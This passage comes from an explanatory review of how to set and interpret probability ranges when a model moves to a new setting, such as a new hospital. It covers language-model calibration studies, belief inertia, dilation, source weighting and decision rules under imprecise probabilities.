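A hospital could use this pattern to choose a radius. Suppose B's average age differs from A's by 0.3 standard deviations and three other characteristics each differ by 0.1. The measured shift is √((0.09 + 3 × 0.01)/4), or about 0.17. If 20% of A's patients have the disease, the standard deviation of the outcome (1 for sick, 0 for healthy) is 0.4. An unmeasured shift of 0.17 standard deviations then changes the rate by at most 0.07. If correcting for the four characteristics leaves the predicted rate at 0.2, the range for B's overall rate is 0.13 to 0.27.

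The unmeasured shift can be larger than the measured one. Jin and colleagues suggest treating the ratio of the unmeasured to the measured shift as roughly normal, for example with a standard deviation of 0.75. The unmeasured shift would then be larger in about 18% of cases. To cover 95% of cases, the hospital would multiply the measured shift by 1.47, giving a wider range of 0.10 to 0.30.

On the experimental data, intervals based on this pattern kept their intended coverage of the target's result. Worst-case intervals did too but were much wider, even though the researchers had used the data to choose their radius. This is the best evidence in this section that a radius can be set from measurements, because the sites differed naturally and the researchers could check every prediction.

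The pattern may not carry over to hospitals. Jin and colleagues explain it with a model in which many small, random influences change recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike. The unmeasured shift tends to be smaller partly because every site assigned treatments at random with the same probabilities, which kept that part of the data fixed. A hospital's disease rate has no such fixed part, so the model would predict measured and unmeasured shifts of similar size. Jin and colleagues also limit their conclusions to sites that try to follow the same procedure. They say the model may fail if one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. Hospitals with different referral rules could differ in the same way. And if B has the same mix of patients as A but records the disease by another criterion, the measured shift is zero and the method allows for no unmeasured shift.

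### When the new hospital is unlike the old ones

The main objection to learning a radius from past environments is that the next one may lie outside their span. A new hospital is almost never an exact mixture of three old ones, because hospitals differ in countless ways and mixtures can vary only in their proportions. But a range for one event requires only that B's disease rate lie between the lowest and highest rates seen so far.

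Even that is unlikely to hold with only a few hospitals. If the hospitals are exchangeable, B's rate is equally likely to take any position among theirs. With k earlier hospitals, the chance that B has the lowest or highest rate is then 2/(k + 1), which is 50% for three hospitals and 5% for 39. More patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reduce this chance.

One option is to add a margin around the old environments, as the contamination model does. This protects against moderate surprises but widens the ranges, and someone still has to choose ε. A single unusual hospital can also make the set much larger.

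Another reply is to apply conformal prediction to hospitals instead of patients. The radius is the largest distance from A among k earlier hospitals, measured using their diagnoses. If B is exchangeable with those hospitals, its distance exceeds the radius with probability at most 1/(k + 1), so 19 earlier hospitals are enough for the radius to cover B with at least 95% probability. This guarantee doesn't require B to be a mixture of the earlier hospitals. But B may not be exchangeable with them, because hospitals that share data for research may differ systematically from those that later install the model.

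A hospital with too few earlier cases can instead ask how large a shift would have to be to change a treatment decision. If doctors treat patients whose disease probability is above 0.3, a patient with a probability of 0.2 at A could exceed that threshold only if the total-variation distance is more than 0.1, contamination is more than 12.5%, or the density ratio is more than 1.5. Doctors who know both hospitals may find it easier to judge whether a shift of that size is plausible than to name the largest shift they can imagine.

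## Do language models give reliable ranges on unfamiliar questions?

Every method so far compares hospital B with a source whose records somebody can inspect. Large language models learn to generate text from enormous amounts of it, but their developers rarely disclose this training data, so the same comparison is usually impossible. A doctor can still paste a patient's findings into one and ask for a lower and an upper probability of disease. In tests on numerical questions, the ranges that language models stated contained the right answer much less often than they should have. There is very little evidence on the ranges they state for probabilities.

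### Stated, sampled and fitted ranges

The simplest kind of range is one the model states in words. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask the model for the smallest plausible and the largest defensible probability that each possible answer is correct. Their program repeats the request until the lower probabilities add up to at most 1. They measure the overall uncertainty as 1 minus that sum, which for a single disease is the width of its range.

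A stated range could draw on anything the model has learned, including how reliable its knowledge of a subject is. But the range is generated text, and nothing in the model forces the numbers to be consistent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up the single confidence values that models gave to each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The sums averaged from about 135% to 315%, and were higher when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own. Repeating the request can correct the sum, but the individual probabilities may still be wrong.

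A sampled range comes from asking the same question several times, rewording it, or asking several models, and then taking the lowest and highest answers. It measures how much the answers vary.

A fitted range corrects the model's original range using calibration questions, whose answers are known. The usual method is conformal prediction, which scores each calibration question by how far the true answer y falls outside the model's lower limit L and upper limit U. The score is max(L − y, y − U), which is negative when y is inside the range. For every new question, the method subtracts the conformal threshold for these scores from the lower limit and adds it to the upper limit. The coverage guarantee again requires the calibration and new questions to be exchangeable.

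### Agreement among samples

Suppose a doctor asks a model a hundred times for the disease rate at hospital B. Every answer falls between 9% and 11%, because the only rate in the model's training data is from hospital A. The true rate at B is 28%. Asking another thousand times would give a more precise estimate of the model's typical answer, but the answers would still be wrong.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) reports 90% intervals for the language model Llama-2-7B that contained about 91% of the numbers the model itself generated. The intervals therefore describe the model's output accurately, but this result is no evidence of how often they contain the true values.

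Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, separate the two problems. Among answers with the same reported confidence:

|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |agreement − confidence| + |accuracy − agreement|

Here agreement is the chance that a second run gives the same answer. More samples can reduce the first term on the right but not the second, which is often small in practice. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, the agreement rate over 100 samples had an expected calibration error of 0.090 as a measure of confidence, compared with 0.197 for the probabilities that the models gave to their own words. The agreement rate's error was much lower on mathematics (0.037) than on general questions (0.144). Zollo and colleagues warn that their method inherits the error when a model is consistently wrong.

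### How often stated intervals contain the answer

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok) on 500 estimation questions whose answers were powers of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. On average, intervals with a stated confidence of 99% contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly increased coverage. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% at a requested confidence of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

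To explain this, they suggest that each time a model answers, it uses only a random slice of the distribution it has inferred and ignores the tails. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, a 90% interval covers 0.9 × 0.65, or 59%, and a 99% interval covers 64%. These figures are close to GPT-4o-mini's coverage. If the hypothesis is right, asking many times and combining the limits would recover the full distribution the model inferred, though that distribution may be wrong.

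Two corrections improved coverage. The first built GPT-4o-mini's intervals from the probabilities it gave to each power of ten, instead of asking it to state limits in words. This raised coverage to 85%, 89% and 90% at the three levels, so the output probabilities contained information about the model's uncertainty that its stated limits left out. The second was the conformal correction above, which brought all three models close to the requested coverage. At the 99% level, it also reduced a penalty for wide intervals and misses by 59%. However, the 500 calibration questions came from the same collection as the test questions, so the result doesn't show that the correction would work on a different subject.

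In a more demanding test, *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 numerical forecasting questions with outcomes between September 2025 and January 2026. All the models had documented training cut-offs before September 2025, and they could search an archive of earlier news. The researchers asked for 90% intervals, and coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

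The shortfall depended on the question and the prompt. Most models' ranges contained over 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000. GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt didn't name a confidence level. More reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but did not consistently help GPT-5.1. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so current models may have higher coverage than those tested.

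Qin and Andriushchenko also found that models gave wider intervals when their estimates were further from the truth, which is what a useful range should do. But they divided both the width and the error by the true value. An unexpectedly small true value increases both figures, so the calculation could have produced part of the pattern.

Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026) report the lowest coverage, in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*. They asked eight models to predict how well four algorithms would work out which variables in a dataset influence which others. Of the 1,664 ranges the models gave, 15.9% contained the algorithm's average result over 100 runs. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 39.4%. There is no clear target to compare these figures with, because only one of the three prompts asked for a 95% range and the researchers averaged the ranges from all three.

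Their comparison of familiar and unfamiliar data is more informative. Nine of the datasets are standard, and the models had probably read about them. The researchers generated the other four themselves. The average width of the ranges rose from 4.34 on the standard datasets to 9.83 on the new ones, yet coverage fell from 17.7% to 11.7%. The ranges may have widened for reasons other than unfamiliarity. One of the four performance measures counts wrong connections, so it tends to be larger for larger networks, and it largely determines the average width because the other three measures run only from 0 to 1.

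Two other studies found similar results. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for 95% intervals for population statistics on personality, health and pay. Far fewer than 95% of the intervals contained the true value, though a conformal correction reduced the shortfall. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six leading models to estimate real-world quantities as probability distributions. These distributions were about as informative as five observations from the actual data, and the models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. By that measure, a doctor could learn as much about hospital B from the records of a handful of its patients as from a language model.

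### Ranges for probabilities are almost untested

All these intervals are for numbers that people can look up. A range of 0.1 to 0.4 for a patient's disease probability is harder to check. Yang and colleagues' experiments come closest to checking ranges of this kind. In one, GPT-5-mini had to infer a rule for scrambling words from examples in which some letters were randomly in lower case. With more examples, the model made fewer errors and its stated ranges narrowed. When lower-case letters became more common, the ranges hardly changed. In this task, the width therefore varied with missing knowledge and was largely unaffected by chance variation, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be.

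On 200 real, difficult multiple-choice questions, the chance that a wrong answer had a wider range than a right one was 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.73 when a single stated confidence replaced the range. For GPT-5 the two methods were almost equal, at 0.862 and 0.859. Like the detection scores for images, these results depend only on the order of the widths, so they don't show that the ranges were wide enough.

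The word-scrambling task could have tested coverage, because its true probabilities can be calculated. For example, if each letter of a four-letter answer is in lower case with probability 0.25, the all-capitals version has a probability of 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Yang and colleagues formed ranges for such answers from the probabilities stated by three models, but again scored them on ranking.

None of these studies compares stated lower and upper probabilities with how often the events happened. Höltgen's count would make this comparison easy for forecasting questions. There is also no evidence on whether a correction fitted to ranges on one subject works on another. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes earlier work applying credal sets to language as measuring the diversity of outputs, which is different from coverage.

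### Two tests of single confidences under shift

The evidence is better on how single-number confidence behaves when the subject changes. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on about 30,000 mathematics problems. Each model stated its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The training rewarded the model for matching the first number to the share of several attempts that succeeded, and the second to whether that particular answer was right. Finlay and colleagues then tested the second number on science questions (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The arrows go from the model before this training to the model after it.

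| Questions | 7B: ECE | 7B: Brier score | 30B: ECE | 30B: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (source) | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.208 → 0.130 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.144 → 0.115 |
| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.415 → 0.246 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.259 → 0.205 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.269 → 0.173 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.300 → 0.170 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.585 → 0.163 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.849 → 0.214 |

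The improvement carried over to every new subject, but the models remained far too confident on SimpleQA, where they answered only about 5% of questions correctly. Reporting a confidence of 0.05 every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.05, much better than either model's, but choosing that value requires labelled questions from SimpleQA. Another training method also did slightly better than CALIBER on SimpleQA with the larger model.

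Results on mathematics were again a poor guide to performance elsewhere. When the researchers swapped the two training targets, the 7B model's ECE was slightly lower on mathematics (0.024) but much higher on SimpleQA (0.529).

Zollo and colleagues' method, binary agreement, does not require knowing the correct answers. It generates two answers to each calibration question and records only whether they agree. One version uses isotonic regression to convert the model's word probabilities into an expected agreement rate. Another first learns a new score from the model's internal state. After calibration, both versions need only one answer per question. The researchers calibrated on some languages and tested on others, and did the same with two sets of mathematics problems and three sets of general questions. Each cell gives the ECE, then the Brier score.

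| Shift | Word probabilities, uncorrected | Word probabilities, corrected | Learned score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between languages | 0.135, 0.169 | 0.081, 0.153 | 0.076, 0.139 |
| Between mathematics sets | 0.101, 0.127 | 0.140, 0.153 | 0.095, 0.126 |
| Between general question sets | 0.290, 0.315 | 0.180, 0.257 | 0.157, 0.244 |

The learned score was the safer choice, but it barely helped when the calibration and test questions came from different mathematics sets. In that case, correcting the word probabilities made them worse than leaving them uncorrected, although the same correction had the lowest average ECE of the label-free methods when both sets of questions came from the same source. Without a shift, the method guarantees that confidence approaches the agreement rate as the calibration set grows. Zollo and colleagues note that even this guarantee fails under a shift.

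### What counts as unfamiliar?

In these two tests, "shift" means a change from the calibration questions. The models had trained on much broader text, and outsiders can't tell whether it contained the test questions or close paraphrases of them. A model might do well on a subject absent from the calibration questions because its confidence adapts, or because its training text covered that subject.

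Density-ratio weighting requires knowing how much more common each kind of question is in use than in the source, which is impossible if the source is undisclosed text. A hospital could use its own calibration questions as the source instead. For a fixed model and a question with a fixed answer, the chance of a correct reply doesn't depend on which collection the question came from, so the covariate shift assumption holds almost automatically. But the weights would be hard to estimate for text, and the two collections may share few similar questions.

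Distance-based methods have the same problem. Local relative likelihood, for example, relies on stored training cases. Decalibration avoided the problem for CLIP by using labelled images from the new task. Distance from a set of calibration questions does not measure distance from the training text, because a question unlike any of them may appear in that text many times and a question that looks similar to them may not appear at all.

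Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, left distance from the reference data out of their score for predicting a language model's errors, because some unusual inputs were easy and the model gave confident wrong answers to some inputs that resembled that data. Their score instead used signs of uncertainty in the model's output. They used labelled data to set a threshold that allowed 10% errors among the questions answered. Under shift, the error rate exceeded that limit in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. It did so in 9 to 14 tests when the model answered only if a conformal set contained a single option, although conformal prediction doesn't guarantee the error rate among such answers.

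Testing a model on outcomes that came after its training data partly solves this, because the model can't have read about them, but a question about a future date can have an answer that is already known. One of the example questions in QuantSightBench asks how much climate finance developed nations have agreed to provide each year by 2035. Governments settled on the answer, 300 billion dollars, at UN talks in November 2024, before the test's news archive begins. If other questions have the same flaw, coverage on outcomes that were still unknown could be lower than the reported figures.

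Hospital B's unpublished records are a safer test, since a model is unlikely to have trained on them. The hospital could ask the model for a range for each patient with a confirmed diagnosis, leaving the diagnosis out of the prompt, and compare the ranges with the number of sick patients in each group. It could then use the same diagnoses to correct the ranges for later patients.

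## Why do some ranges become very wide or grow with more evidence?

With some methods, confirmed diagnoses from hospital B don't narrow the hospital's probability ranges as they should, and a new test result or another hospital's records can widen a range. Some of this width reflects real ignorance. The rest comes from the choice of priors, a single unusual source, or the way a program computes the bounds.

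### Belief inertia

Suppose hospital B has confirmed the diagnoses of n patients with certain findings, h of whom are sick, and wants the probability that the next such patient is sick. A common type of Bayesian prior has a starting probability t and a strength λ. After the n diagnoses, it gives the probability:

(λt + h) / (λ + n)

The prior works like λ imaginary patients, a share t of whom are sick. The estimate from any such prior approaches the true rate as real patients accumulate, but very slowly if λ is large. If 500 of 1,000 real patients are sick and t = 0.9, the estimate is 0.501 with λ = 2 but still 0.90 with λ = 1,000,000.

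If a credal set contains all these priors, its range for the next patient stays at 0 to 1 however many diagnoses B confirms. For any given value in that range, some priors are strong enough to keep the probability near it despite the evidence. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

Excluding extreme starting probabilities doesn't let evidence narrow the range. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* proves that if the starting probabilities cover everything between 0.1 and 0.9, the range never becomes narrower than that. For example, a prior with a starting probability of t = 0.86 and the weight of λ = 35,000 imaginary patients still gives 0.85 after 500 of 1,000 real patients turn out to be sick. Limiting the ratio of imaginary sick to imaginary healthy patients restricts only the starting probability, so the same theorem applies, although Vallinder suggests that this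 limit would make learning possible.

What has to be limited is λ. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which goes back to Peter Walley's work in the 1990s, allows every starting probability but no strength above a chosen number s. Its bounds are:

lower = h / (n + s), upper = (h + s) / (n + s)

The lower bound treats s imaginary patients as healthy, and the upper bound treats them as sick. With 6 sick patients out of 10 and s = 2, the range is 6/12 to 8/12, or 0.50 to 0.67. The table shows how the range depends on s:

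| Limit s | 6 sick of 10 | 60 sick of 100 | 600 sick of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.599 to 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.599 to 0.601 |
| 10 | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.594 to 0.604 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 to 1.00 | 0.05 to 0.96 | 0.300 to 0.800 |
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Choosing s means deciding how quickly real patients should outweigh the prior. After n patients, the width is s/(n + s), so it falls to one half when n equals s. The data can't determine s, because the width doesn't depend on how many of the patients are sick.

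At s = 1, the model gives exactly the Venn–Abers range for patients who all have the same score, and it shares that method's limitations for any s. It doesn't protect against shift. Its range covers only the priors' predictions for the next patient, so it isn't a confidence interval for the true rate.

### Is inertia a general problem?

Vallinder argues that if a credal set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence, as James Joyce holds, inertia affects nearly every belief, not just beliefs about coins. Almost every distribution is compatible before any evidence arrives. A rule such as "if you know that a claim's chance is 0.3, believe the claim to degree 0.3" restricts only what to believe after learning the chance. Observed frequencies don't narrow the range, for the reason above. A coin's symmetry doesn't narrow it either, because using it requires knowing that the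 time of day, for instance, makes no difference to the toss, and that belief also starts with a vacuous range. The range for any claim would therefore stay at 0 to 1 unless the evidence logically settled the claim. Leaving out the strongest priors avoids this result but goes beyond the evidence, which was Joyce's objection to single probabilities.

In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) accepts that someone with a vacuous prior can't learn from evidence, and thinks this is the right response to complete ignorance. Such a person doesn't know whether one toss is evidence about the next, so their credal set includes distributions under which a head makes tails almost certain on the following toss. But people usually know more about a problem's structure, for example that the order of the tosses doesn't matter, and then a limit on λ is enough for them to learn.

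Bradley argues that such a limit can express how much risk of error a person accepts, in reply to critics who call any such limit arbitrary. For example, someone might require a lower probability of at least 0.5 after 6 successes in 10 trials, which limits s to at most 2.

Bradley also argues that the imprecise Dirichlet model avoids an arbitrariness that affects single probabilities. In a puzzle by Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. Treating sides below and above 1 metre as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube's side is at most 1 metre. But the cubes' faces have areas of up to 4 square metres, and treating four equal bands of area as equally likely gives the same event a probability of 1/4. The Dirichlet model starts with a range of 0 to 1 under both descriptions and gives the same range under both after the same data.

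The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Vallinder also recommends either a partly subjective choice of priors or a richer model that attaches weights to them, and mainly disputes how much advantage ranges then have over single probabilities. For hospital B, the choice of s matters much less as data accumulate. Moving from s = 1 to s = 10 widens the range from 0.09 to 0.50 after ten patients, but moves neither end by as much as 0.01 after a thousand.

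### Dilation

Evidence can also widen a range that started narrow. The best-known example, by the philosopher Roger White, uses two coins. One is fair. The other has a black side and a grey side, and its probability q of landing black could be anything from 0 to 1. The tosses are independent. Someone then announces only whether the coins "agree", meaning that they landed heads and black or tails and grey.

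1. The probability of heads with black is q/2, and that of tails with grey is (1 − q)/2.
2. These add up to 1/2, so the coins agree with probability 1/2 whatever q is.
3. If they agree, the probability of heads is (q/2)/(1/2) = q.
4. If they disagree, it is 1 − q.

Since q could be anything, the range for heads widens from exactly 0.5 to the full interval from 0 to 1, whichever announcement is made. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler define dilation as occurring when every possible result of an observation gives a range that strictly contains the original one.

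This can happen in a hospital too. Suppose a patient's probability of disease is 0.2 and B tries a new scanner. The scanner is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients, but B knows only that its accuracy is between 0.4 and 0.9. A positive scan changes the probability from 0.2 to a range of 0.14 to 0.69, and a negative scan changes it to a range of 0.03 to 0.27. Both ranges contain 0.2, so B knows before scanning that its range will widen.

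### Is dilation a defect?

Critics of ranges find dilation absurd because it seems to give people a reason to refuse free information, or even to pay to avoid it. By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, free information is worth having for someone who maximises expected value.

Relying on the known chance also conflicts with deferring to one's better-informed future self. Before the announcement, a person knows that they will soon have a range of 0 to 1 for heads, only because they will know more. If they adopt that range now, they ignore that the coin is fair, but if they don't, they disregard the opinion of their future self, who has more evidence.

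Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation isn't mysterious, because it occurs only when the event and the observation may be related. If the two are independent under every distribution in the set, the observation can't change the range. White's two coins are independent, but the fair coin and the announcement are not. "Agree" is strong evidence for heads if q is 0.9 and for tails if q is 0.1.

They also suggest that a person could treat the announcement as irrelevant and keep a probability of 0.5 for heads, which is more doubtful. To defend this, they describe someone who bets one euro at even odds on the fair coin whenever the coins agree, and chooses heads or tails by tossing a third, fair coin. This person's expected loss is zero whatever q is. But random guessing has zero expected loss in any such bet, even if q is known to be 0.9, so the bet doesn't show that 0.5 is the right probability.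 If the tosses are independent, the probability of heads after "agree" is q, so keeping 0.5 amounts to assuming that q is 0.5.

Joyce's defence is more convincing. After "agree" the probability of heads is q, and after "disagree" it is 1 − q. The two ranges are the same but the beliefs are opposite, so there is no single future opinion to adopt in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that lower and upper probabilities leave out part of what a credal set contains. In the scanner example, the updated probabilities for each possible reliability average 0.2 over the two results, weighted by how likely each result is. With a reliability of 0.9, a positive scan has probability 0.26 and raises the disease probability to 0.69, while a negative one has probability 0.74 and lowers it to 0.03. The expected change is therefore zero under each distribution in the set, though the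 ends of the range come from different distributions.

Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that the conflict doesn't depend on sets of probabilities, or on numbers at all. They consider someone who only compares events by how probable they seem. This person judges heads and tails equally probable and makes no comparison between black and grey. Suppose they could still judge heads and tails equal after hearing that the coins agree:

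1. The announcement leaves only "heads with black" and "tails with grey". They must already have judged these equally probable.
2. Adding "heads with grey" to both makes heads as probable as grey.
3. Adding "tails with black" to both instead makes black as probable as tails.
4. Heads and tails are equally probable, so black and grey must be too. But the person made no such comparison.

They must therefore give up the judgement that heads and tails are equally probable, and the same happens if the coins land differently. Rejecting the rule behind the second and third steps is worse, because then just learning how the second coin landed makes them give up the judgement about the first.

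Eva and Stern describe three ways to avoid the problem and don't choose between them. A person can set aside the known chance, compare black with grey despite having no evidence, or stop deferring to their future self in such cases. They suggest that overriding a future self who has no opinion is less troubling than overriding one with a definite opinion, though the future self has no opinion because they know more. Some forms of dilation don't affect people who only make comparisons. If the first coin is known to favour heads, such a person can go on judging heads more probable than tails, whereas a set of probabilities still dilates.

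Dilation is therefore a poor reason to reject ranges, at least for anyone who thinks it reasonable to withhold judgement about the second coin. It also shows that hospital B would benefit from measuring the scanner's reliability. Suppose B tests the scanner on 100 patients with known diagnoses and it is correct for 80 of them. An approximate 95% confidence interval for its reliability is 0.72 to 0.88. A positive scan then gives a disease probability of 0.39 to 0.65, and a negative one gives 0.03 to 0.09. Neither range contains 0.2 any more, because the hospital has good evidence that the scanner is right more often than not.

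### One unusual source

A range can also widen because the evidence comes from more places. In *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2025) describe a scientist who has insulin measurements from several German hospitals but doesn't know how well each hospital represents the country. The paper's credal set is the set of all weighted averages of the hospitals' distributions. Adding another hospital can enlarge this set but never shrink it.

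Suppose four hospitals have disease rates of 0.15, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 for similar patients. The range is 0.15 to 0.22. If a fifth hospital has a rate of 0.60, the range becomes 0.15 to 0.60, more than six times as wide, while a plain average of the rates rises only from 0.19 to 0.27.

This stretching can make the range more likely to contain B's rate. If the hospitals and B are exchangeable, the chance that B's rate falls outside the range drops from 40% with four hospitals to 33% with five. But the fifth hospital may record the disease by a different criterion, or its rate may be due to chance. If 30 hospitals each have 20 patients and a true rate of 20%, the probability that at least one records a rate of 40% or more is 62%. Estimating each hospital's rate partly from the others' data would reduce stretching due to chance, but it assumes that the hospitals are somewhat alike.

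Trimming removes the hospitals with the lowest and highest rates, which narrows the range in the example to 0.18–0.22. It also doubles the chance of missing B's rate, from 33% to 67% with five hospitals and from 5% to 10% with 39. This removes protection against B being unusual, which may be why the hospital wanted a range.

Weighting the sources is less drastic. If a hospital could fix the exact weight of every source, it would get a single number, but it can instead limit the weight of any one source. With a limit of 40%, the highest average in the example is 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.37 and the lowest is 0.17. This range is less than half as wide as the full one, but it rules out the possibility that B is just like the hospital with a rate of 0.15 or the one with a rate of 0.60.

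Chau and colleagues provide a test for whether a new distribution lies inside the set. They use part of the data to find the weighted average of the old sources that best matches the new one, then use the rest to test whether the two still differ. In simulations, splitting the data equally between these steps produced too many false alarms, even in large samples. Giving a growing share to the first step lowered the false alarm rate to the intended 5%.

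Hospital B could apply this test to its undiagnosed patients to check whether its inputs look like a mixture of those at earlier hospitals. A mismatch would be a warning, but the risks could still differ even if the inputs matched. With enough data the test also detects tiny differences, so a mismatch doesn't show how much the new source would widen the range.

### Width from computation

Even a well-chosen credal set can produce a bad range if a program stores or searches it badly. Many programs keep only a lower and an upper probability for each class. These bounds form a box that can be much larger than the original set. Suppose two models give these probabilities for four diagnoses:

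| Diagnosis | Model 1 | Model 2 | Stored bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial pneumonia | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Viral pneumonia | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Heart failure | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Asthma | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

Both models put the total probability of the two types of pneumonia at 0.5, and so does every average of the models. But the stored bounds also allow 0.1 for each type of pneumonia and 0.4 for each of the other two diagnoses, or the reverse, so the range they give for pneumonia is 0.2 to 0.8.

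Interval neural networks can have a similar problem if they calculate bounds one layer at a time. Suppose a value between 0 and 1 feeds two units, and the network's final log-odds are the difference between them. The two units are always equal, so the difference is 0 and the true probability is 0.5. A program that treats the units as unrelated gets log-odds between −1 and 1, which is a probability range of 0.27 to 0.73.

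Errors that make a range too narrow are more dangerous than errors that make it too wide. The upper probability is the largest value in the set, and an incomplete search may miss it. Suppose nine of ten networks give a patient a disease probability of 0.1 and the tenth gives 0.9. The upper probability over all weighted averages is 0.9, but a program that tries 100 random sets of weights will typically find a maximum of only about 0.44, because random weights rarely favour one network strongly. The program can avoid this error by checking each network's output, since the highest average is always the output of a single network. Sets defined by a condition such as relative likelihood have no short list of members to check, so a search may stop too early without any sign that it has.

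### Finding the cause of a wide range

More data should narrow a range if the data bear on the question. A hospital can test for inertia by generating artificial diagnoses for 1,000 patients at a known rate, such as 0.3, and giving them to the method as if they came from B. If the range for the next patient is still close to 0 to 1, the priors are the cause. In a similar test, an infinite conformal set becomes finite once there are enough comparable patients. Using real records from A would be misleading, because they fit both the mild and the severe version of hospital B. The range for B's unfamiliar patients should therefore stay wide however many of A's records are added.

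Running the method on familiar patients also helps explain wide ranges. If their ranges are just as wide, as with some of the very wide probability boxes, unfamiliarity can't be the main reason.

The easiest way to recognise dilation is to fix the unknown quantity and recalculate. If the scanner's reliability is set at 0.8, each scan result gives a single probability, 0.50 for a positive scan and 0.06 for a negative one. All the width therefore came from not knowing the reliability, which the hospital can measure. If the range stayed wide at every fixed value, the hospital would need to look for another cause.

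To find which source is stretching the range, the hospital can leave out one source at a time. Removing the source hospital with a rate of 0.60 reduces the width from 0.45 to 0.07, while removing any other reduces it by at most 0.03. This identifies the source to investigate, but determining whether its rate is an error requires checking how that hospital selects its patients and records the disease.

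The hospital can check for computational error by calculating the range in two ways. The first takes the lowest and highest probabilities among actual members of the set, and the exact range is at least this wide. The second uses guaranteed outer bounds, such as those from a box, which always contain the exact range. If the two results are nearly the same, the width comes from the set itself. For pneumonia, the first method gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.2 to 0.8, so the hospital needs a better calculation rather than more patients.

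## How can a decision be made from a range?

A hospital may have to make a decision before it can narrow the range. Suppose a patient at hospital B has a disease probability between 0.1 and 0.4. Treatment causes a loss of 0.2 whether or not the patient is sick, and it prevents all the harm from the disease. Untreated disease causes a loss of 1. If p is the probability of disease, the expected loss is 0.2 for treating and p for waiting. A doctor with a single probability would treat if it were above 0.2, but this range includes values both above and below 0.2.

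### Rules that settle the choice and rules that don't

The table shows six rules applied to the patient. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares all of them except the Hurwicz rule.

| Rule | How it works | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (Gamma-maximin) | Compare the highest expected losses: 0.2 for treating, 0.4 for waiting | Treat |
| Best case (Gamma-maximax) | Compare the lowest expected losses: 0.2 for treating, 0.1 for waiting | Wait |
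| Hurwicz | Give the worst case weight w and the best case weight 1 − w: 0.2 for treating, 0.1 + 0.3w for waiting | Treat if w is above 1/3 |
| E-admissibility | Keep each option that is best under at least one probability in the range | Open |
| Maximality | Drop an option only if one alternative is better under every probability | Open |
| Interval dominance | Drop an option only if its lowest expected loss is above another option's highest | Open |

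The first three rules produce a decision because they combine the evidence with an attitude towards uncertainty. No patient data can show what w should be. The other three rules would all lead to treatment if further evidence narrowed the range to 0.25–0.4.

E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are two options, but they can differ when there are more. For example, the options might include a moderate drug that adds a loss of 0.15 and prevents 70% of the harm, and a weak drug that adds a loss of 0.08 and prevents 10%.

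| Option | Expected loss | Over the range | Interval dominance | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.2 | 0.20 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Wait | p | 0.10 to 0.40 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Moderate drug | 0.15 + 0.3p | 0.18 to 0.27 | Keep | Keep | Drop |
| Weak drug | 0.08 + 0.9p | 0.17 to 0.44 | Keep | Drop | Drop |

Waiting beats the weak drug at every probability in the range, but interval dominance does not show this because it compares only the ends of the two options' intervals. The moderate drug beats waiting when p is above 0.21 and beats treatment when p is below 0.17, so neither waiting nor treatment is better than the moderate drug across the whole range. Still, the moderate drug is never the best option, because at least one of the other two beats it at every probability.

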